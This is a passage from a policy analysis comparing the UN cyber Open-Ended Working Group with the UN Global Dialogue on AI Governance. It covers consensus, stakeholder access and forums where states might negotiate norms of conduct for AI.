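Governments also disagreed about humanitarian law, which protects civilians in armed conflict. Many wanted to confirm that it covers cyber operations, but opponents worried that discussing the rules of cyber war would make such a war seem acceptable. The UN OEWG's final text lists humanitarian law among the subjects discussed and repeats a 2021 passage calling for more study of how its principles apply. Digital Watch therefore slightly overstates the omission when it concludes that the subject found no place in the text. Still, the text goes no further on humanitarian law than the sixth GGE did four years earlier.

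A proposal for a permanent group on international law also failed, despite support from many African and Latin American states. Some supporters wanted to clarify existing law, while Zimbabwe hoped to move towards a new treaty, which the United States feared. The EU instead objected that a separate group would isolate law from the other topics.

### Was it worth the effort?

Supporters cite participation as the OEWG's main achievement. Katherine Getao of DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, told Digital Watch that countries on every continent now better understood what they need to do, and that the OEWG had stimulated regional work in Africa. Kastelic's figures give some support to the claim that smaller states were active, since Fiji, Mauritius and El Salvador are among the 36 delegations that spoke at least ten times on norms. Most UN members spoke less often, although many relied on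 a regional group to speak for them.

Defenders of the group also note that it adopted every report by consensus despite Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza. Eugene Tan, a researcher in Singapore, told Digital Watch that most states had also resisted attempts to weaken earlier commitments. Hurel argues that agreed language is useful even without enforcement, because governments can cite it when they accuse others. France and Czechia have both done so when publicly blaming another state for a cyberattack.

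Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, is much less impressed. He regards the 11 norms as statements of the obvious that states routinely ignore. Cybercrime has grown since 2015, and so has "pre-positioning", which means hiding malicious software in another country's infrastructure for later use. A state that breaks a norm faces only some embarrassment. Devanny also doubts that diplomats can speak for their own military and intelligence services, which may carry on as before. He considers capacity-building the real success of cyber diplomacy, but warns that the United States and Britain are cutting it. He expects more progress from smaller groups of countries.

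His evidence shows that the norms have not stopped harmful behaviour, but it is harder to know whether that behaviour would have been worse without them. A small expert group wrote the norms, so universal membership did not cause their weakness.

Lewis blames universal membership for some of the OEWG's problems. He calls the 2015 agreement the high point of UN cyber talks and says that opening them to all states diluted them, because states with advanced capabilities will not discuss those capabilities seriously with outsiders. He also points out that espionage was never on the agenda and that states discussed offensive operations only in general terms. This made agreement easier but left out much of what makes cyberspace dangerous. Still, Lewis credits the OEWG with widening the discussion and keeping it going.

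The record only partly supports his argument about size. Two of the six GGEs failed despite having few members, and relations between the major powers worsened after 2015, which would have made it hard for a group of any size to agree on new norms. His point about the agenda is stronger, because the GGEs avoided the same subjects.

*Australia and partners need a new and imaginative agenda*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that the group spent too much time on institutional process and too little on urgent threats. It also says influence has shifted towards China. Experienced American and Russian negotiators have left, and China's Wang Lei is now the longest-serving delegate. By its account, China resisted wider access for stakeholders and sidelined proposals to hold states more accountable. States removed a draft paragraph that would have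 made them responsible for proxies operating from their territory.

Malisevic criticizes the consensus rule, which lets a few states block what most others want, and he thinks the result has been few tangible improvements in security. This is hard to dispute for the checklist and the legal questions. But the same rule kept Russia, China and the United States in one forum, and a majority vote on any of these subjects could have led to rival bodies again, as in 2018.

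### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The General Assembly established the Global Mechanism in December 2025 through resolution 80/16. It has no end date, takes decisions by consensus and holds a review conference every five years. In a normal year, all states meet in plenary for one week, and two thematic groups share another week. One group covers specific security challenges and the other covers capacity-building.

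States elected Egriselda López of El Salvador, who was also co-chairing the first AI Dialogue, to lead the Mechanism for 2026 and 2027. Its organisational session on 30–31 March was largely about procedure. López proposed to appoint two people to run each thematic group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The EU, Japan, Egypt and Nigeria were among those who agreed. Russia, with support from China and Iran, insisted that states approve the appointments by consensus. Russia also objected that developed countries would get half the posts although they make up less than a fifth of the UN's membership.

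States did not settle who would choose the groups' topics either. Several Western governments suggested starting with ransomware and critical infrastructure, and wanted López and the group leaders to decide after consulting states. Iran and Russia wanted all members to decide by consensus.

The non-objection rule survived with small changes. A group of 42 states, led by Canada and Chile, had proposed requiring objectors to give detailed written reasons and allowing a majority vote to overrule them. States instead adopted rules under which the chair consults informally for up to three months after an objection, but admitting the organisation still requires consensus. States reportedly vetoed more than half of the stakeholders who applied in the first accreditation round. Iran argues that the same restrictions apply to the thematic groups, while Canada and its allies want stakeholders to take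 part in those discussions throughout.

The Mechanism's first substantive session was scheduled for 20–24 July 2026, two weeks after the AI Dialogue in Geneva. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December.

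## Is the Dialogue an OEWG for AI?

States do not negotiate at the annual Dialogue, so it is a poor match for the cyber OEWG. The talks on common understandings, due in 2027, are a closer match. The Dialogue and the OEWG are both open to every UN member state and neither can bind anyone, but they differ in most other ways.

| | Cyber OEWG, 2021–2025 | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who may attend | All states, intergovernmental organisations and admitted stakeholders | All states and registered stakeholders |
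| Who decides | Member states, by consensus | Nobody at the annual meeting; governments alone on the common understandings |
| Stakeholder access | Open to NGOs with ECOSOC status; one state could keep out any other group | Registration for each session; a shared plenary with governments |
| Meeting days a year | 11 on average over the five-year mandate | At most 2 |
| Subject | Security and state conduct in cyberspace | Civilian AI, with a focus on development |
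| Scientific input | No scientific body | Annual report by the 40-member Panel |
| Product | Reports that all states adopted | Co-Chairs' summary each year; common understandings in 2027 |
| Lifespan | Five-year mandate, then a permanent successor | Two sessions scheduled; possible review from September 2027 |

The OEWG held 55 days of formal sessions. At two days a year, the Dialogue would not reach that total until 2053.

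Global Partners Digital's two guides for civil society, *UN AI Governance* and *UN Cyber Processes (OEWG & Global Mechanism)*, rate the Dialogue and the OEWG as "partly open", the middle of three levels of openness. But the organisation classes the Dialogue as a multistakeholder forum for discussion and the OEWG as an intergovernmental process that sets norms.

The OEWG and the Dialogue have the same rating, but their barriers differ. A single government could keep a company or campaign group out of the OEWG. At the first Dialogue, one problem was late notice. Four days before it opened, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) reported in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that groups proposing side events had only just learned which ones the organisers had accepted, which made travel hard to arrange. Resolution 79/325 has no rule on admission, so future organisers could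 be stricter. Global Partners Digital warns groups not to assume that access to one session guarantees access to the next.

These ratings are Global Partners Digital's own comparison. The other differences in the table follow from the two bodies' rules and records.

### Does a universal forum settle for less?

A text that all 193 member states accept has more authority than one from any smaller group, but it can go only as far as the most reluctant state allows. The NYU Center on International Cooperation sees this as the central tension in the Dialogue and expects governments to struggle to get past the "lowest common denominator".

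The UN's authority matters to countries that other forums leave out. The High-level Advisory Body found in 2024 that 118 countries took part in none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) uses the figure to argue that the UN should lead. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke, a former negotiator on AI for 134 developing countries, writes that many countries are now trying to correct international tax and debt rules they consider unfair. Oweke explains that these countries would rather help write the rules on AI from the start.

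The OEWG's record mostly confirms the fear of weak agreements. Objections from a few states were enough to remove the proposed use-of-force test from the final report and to postpone the checklist for following the norms.

Universal membership is less clearly to blame, because small expert groups had also failed to agree. The fairest comparison is 2019–2021, when an expert group and the first OEWG worked on the same subject at the same time. Both reached agreement, but the expert group wrote the detailed guidance on the norms. So opening the talks to all states probably made the results less detailed, but did less damage than the consensus rule and bad relations between the major powers.

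Chesterman (2026) defends weak agreements in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, arguing that human rights norms developed partly because governments deliberately began with undemanding commitments that many states could join. The Universal Declaration of 1948 was not binding, and the General Assembly did not adopt the two main treaties based on it until 1966.

This shows that a weak start need not be permanent, but 18 years is a long time in AI. Eleven years after the experts wrote the cyber norms, all of them are still voluntary, and states disagree about whether they should ever become binding.

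Chesterman also points out that agreements among states can achieve only so much, because private companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI. In the Global Digital Compact, governments committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international law, but they only "called on" companies to respect human rights. The OEWG had less of this problem, because many of its norms govern states' own behaviour. The Dialogue at least brings companies into the plenary, although they do not have to commit to anything there.

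### Who would write the first rules?

The OEWG started with the experts' 11 norms. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, all UN members reaffirmed them there and then added detail. In 2021, for example, after cyberattacks during the COVID-19 pandemic, states made clear that the protection of critical infrastructure extends to health care. But they did not agree on any new norms.

The OEWG is good evidence that an open forum can adopt and explain rules that a small group has written, but weak evidence that 193 states can write the first rules themselves, which is closer to the Dialogue's situation. The Panel cannot supply those rules as the GGEs did for the OEWG, because the GGEs could recommend norms and the Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy.

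One reply is that governments already have plenty of texts to work from. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025. Forty-seven countries and the EU have endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The General Assembly adopted the Compact and a resolution on trustworthy AI in 2024. Iran and Cuba questioned the cyber norms because so few states had negotiated them, but that objection does not apply to the Assembly's own texts.

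This reply works fairly well for the Dialogue's own themes, such as transparency and human oversight, but less well for relations between states, since most of these texts describe the qualities of good AI rather than governments' obligations to each other.

Governments can also turn against texts they once supported. The United States led the 2024 resolution, but by 2026 it opposed global AI standards.

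Someone would still have to turn the existing principles into a single agreed list. Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments negotiate a "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes. One annex would set out a common way of testing the most advanced models, and another would help countries recognise each other's rules. They wanted the first two Dialogues to prepare the roadmap, but the Geneva Dialogue produced no draft. They describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so governments would have to negotiate the roadmap in the talks on common understandings or under a new mandate.

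Alternatively, the Assembly could copy the cyber sequence and ask a small group of government experts to write a first draft. That would probably be faster. But the Group of 77 and China wants all governments to play a central role, and might object to starting with a text that only a few had written.

### A hypothetical example: reporting AI incidents

A Co-Chairs' summary avoids the OEWG's main problem because no state can block it. But it commits nobody, and Global Partners Digital notes that the lack of negotiation reduces its political weight. The common understandings do commit states and carry more political weight, but any state can block them.

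Suppose more than 100 states support a proposal that governments should report serious AI incidents to a shared UN register within 30 days, but one state with several of the largest AI companies objects.

A summary lets the Co-Chairs write that many delegations supported a register and that one preferred voluntary arrangements. The objecting state can complain, but it cannot remove the proposal from the summary. No government has to report anything, even if it spoke in favour of the register.

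In an OEWG report, the objecting state can block the sentence. The chair could then delete it, as happened with the use-of-force test, leave it for later, as happened with the checklist, or weaken it until everyone accepts it. The weaker sentence might resemble the cyber norm on software vulnerabilities, which asks states to "encourage responsible reporting" but does not require a government to report any vulnerability itself. Still, the objecting state would have accepted the weaker sentence, so others could later cite it when dealing with that state.

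The objecting state would probably have the same power over the common understandings. The mandate, as quoted by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, requires the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". At the UN, such agreement usually means consensus. The likely compromise would name incident reporting as a priority, without a register or a deadline. The objecting state could also let the full sentence pass and disassociate itself from it, as the United States did with parts of resolution 79/325. The sentence would then stay in the text, but the state with the most relevant companies would not have accepted it.

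Supporters could still take the proposal to the General Assembly and win a vote, as they did when it appointed the Panel. But the result would only be a recommendation, and a government that voted against it would be unlikely to send in reports.

Consensus explains why the wording becomes weak, but majority voting would not make the objecting state report its incidents, and neither would the other procedures. The choice of procedure does affect how useful the text is to other states. The EU's AI Act already requires reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems. If other countries agreed on what counts as a serious incident, they could exchange comparable reports without waiting for the objecting state.

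The common understandings may also be easier to agree on than an OEWG report, because governments only have to agree on priority areas and can do so without settling how existing law applies. But the new Co-Chairs have little more than six months, while Gafoor had several years to build agreement in small steps.

The Dialogue could become more like the OEWG after that. According to Oweke, member states could use the Compact review to give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or to start work on a legal instrument. They could also decide that the UN's AI bodies are ineffective and close them. The Group of 77 and China asked in 2025 for regular negotiated outcomes, which would give every state regular chances to block them.

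### Where could states negotiate norms of conduct?

The Dialogue is mainly about how countries should govern and share a civilian technology, and its mandate excludes military AI, whereas the OEWG was mainly about what states may do to each other. Even if the Dialogue succeeds, it may therefore produce nothing like the cyber norms.

*Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025), a report for the Paris Peace Forum, suggests that this difference matters. It treats cyber policy as a model for governing the hostile use of AI, crediting it with building trust through consensus, establishing that international law applies, giving stakeholders a larger role and improving practical cooperation. It also lists four problems: slow negotiations, difficulty deciding which threats matter most, overlapping rules and weak enforcement. The report came out six months before resolution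 79/325, so it compares two policy fields rather than the Dialogue and the OEWG. It also draws on a survey of only 50 people, mostly from Europe and North America.

They conclude that governments find it somewhat easier to discuss security and the use of a technology than to control innovation on ethical grounds. If so, states have excluded from the Dialogue a part of the subject on which they are most likely to agree. The later evidence is mixed. Governments in Geneva did divide over human rights, but they found more common ground on access and capacity-building, which are not security subjects. The OEWG also had some of its worst disagreements over security.

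*Principles of Responsible State Behavior* (Maroz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to extend the cyber norms to AI. Maroz, a legal scholar at the Belarusian State University, considers a treaty premature because the risks are still too uncertain. He instead proposes 12 voluntary principles, which could prepare the way for a treaty later.

Six of the 11 cyber norms reappear almost word for word in the AI text, with AI in place of information technology. Under these norms, for example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts with AI, and should respond when another state asks for help because its critical infrastructure is under attack. The AI text also keeps the loophole in the norm against attacking critical infrastructure, so a state could still argue that its own attack was lawful.

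Maroz's additions would be harder to negotiate. One would have states not integrate AI with nuclear weapons. Another would prohibit AI systems that pose a high risk to international peace, but it doesn't define them. A third would rule out "unilateral coercive measures" affecting other countries' peaceful AI activities. China could use that wording against American export controls on chips, so the United States would almost certainly reject it.

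Maroz gives the UN the leading role but does not choose a forum within it. There are several candidates:

- **The Global Mechanism** is the natural place for AI-enabled cyberattacks. It is permanent and open to all states, and it has inherited the existing norms. These apply to an attack on a power grid whether or not the attacker uses AI.
- **The UN's military tracks** could deal with weapons. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024, and an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has met since 2017. Chesterman describes its progress as halting, and observes that the states most able to deploy such weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits.
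- **The Security Council** held formal briefings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, neither with a vote, according to Natorski. It could act on a particular threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision.
- **The Dialogue** could discuss conduct that is neither military nor a cyberattack. A norm that governments should warn each other about a dangerous failure in a civilian AI system would fit its theme of safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

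Rice and Lindsey Curtet would start with the first option, adapting existing cyber rules and writing new ones only for severe risks that those rules cannot cover. They expected AI to change the speed and number of attacks more than their nature, at least in the short term. That judgement has looked less convincing since November 2025, when, as Maroz notes, the AI company Anthropic disclosed the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The case also exposes a gap in the cyber framework, since states never put espionage on the OEWG's agenda.

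Maroz finds other gaps in the cyber reports, which do not specifically cover disinformation, autonomous AI agents or the combination of AI with biotechnology. Parts of these subjects might fit the Dialogue, but governments have shown little interest in assigning them to any forum. EJIL: Talk! found that national statements in Geneva offered very little on where states could stop AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security.

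### The World Summit as a precedent

Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar look to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) instead. This UN process on digital development is more than two decades old, and its 2026 forum took place in the same venue and week as the first Dialogue. They praise it for including companies and civil society, connecting digital policy to development and not trying to centralise rule-making. They think its main failure is a lack of concrete results and accountability.

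They do not mention the OEWG, so they are not arguing that WSIS is the better precedent. But the documents support that conclusion for the annual meeting. WSIS and the Dialogue both focus on development and commit to involving stakeholders. The Dialogue is probably most similar to the Internet Governance Forum, which came out of WSIS and holds open, non-binding discussions on internet policy. In 2025 the UN made the forum's mandate permanent, even though participants were still debating how to make it more effective.

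That precedent is reassuring about the Dialogue's survival but discouraging about its results. To avoid the same outcome, Pielemeier and colleagues want the Dialogue to seek ambitious commitments from governments and companies and track whether they keep them. Governments could start doing this without negotiating a common text, since each could make its own commitment. The Internet Governance Forum is a much weaker guide to the common understandings, because it does not ask governments to negotiate any.
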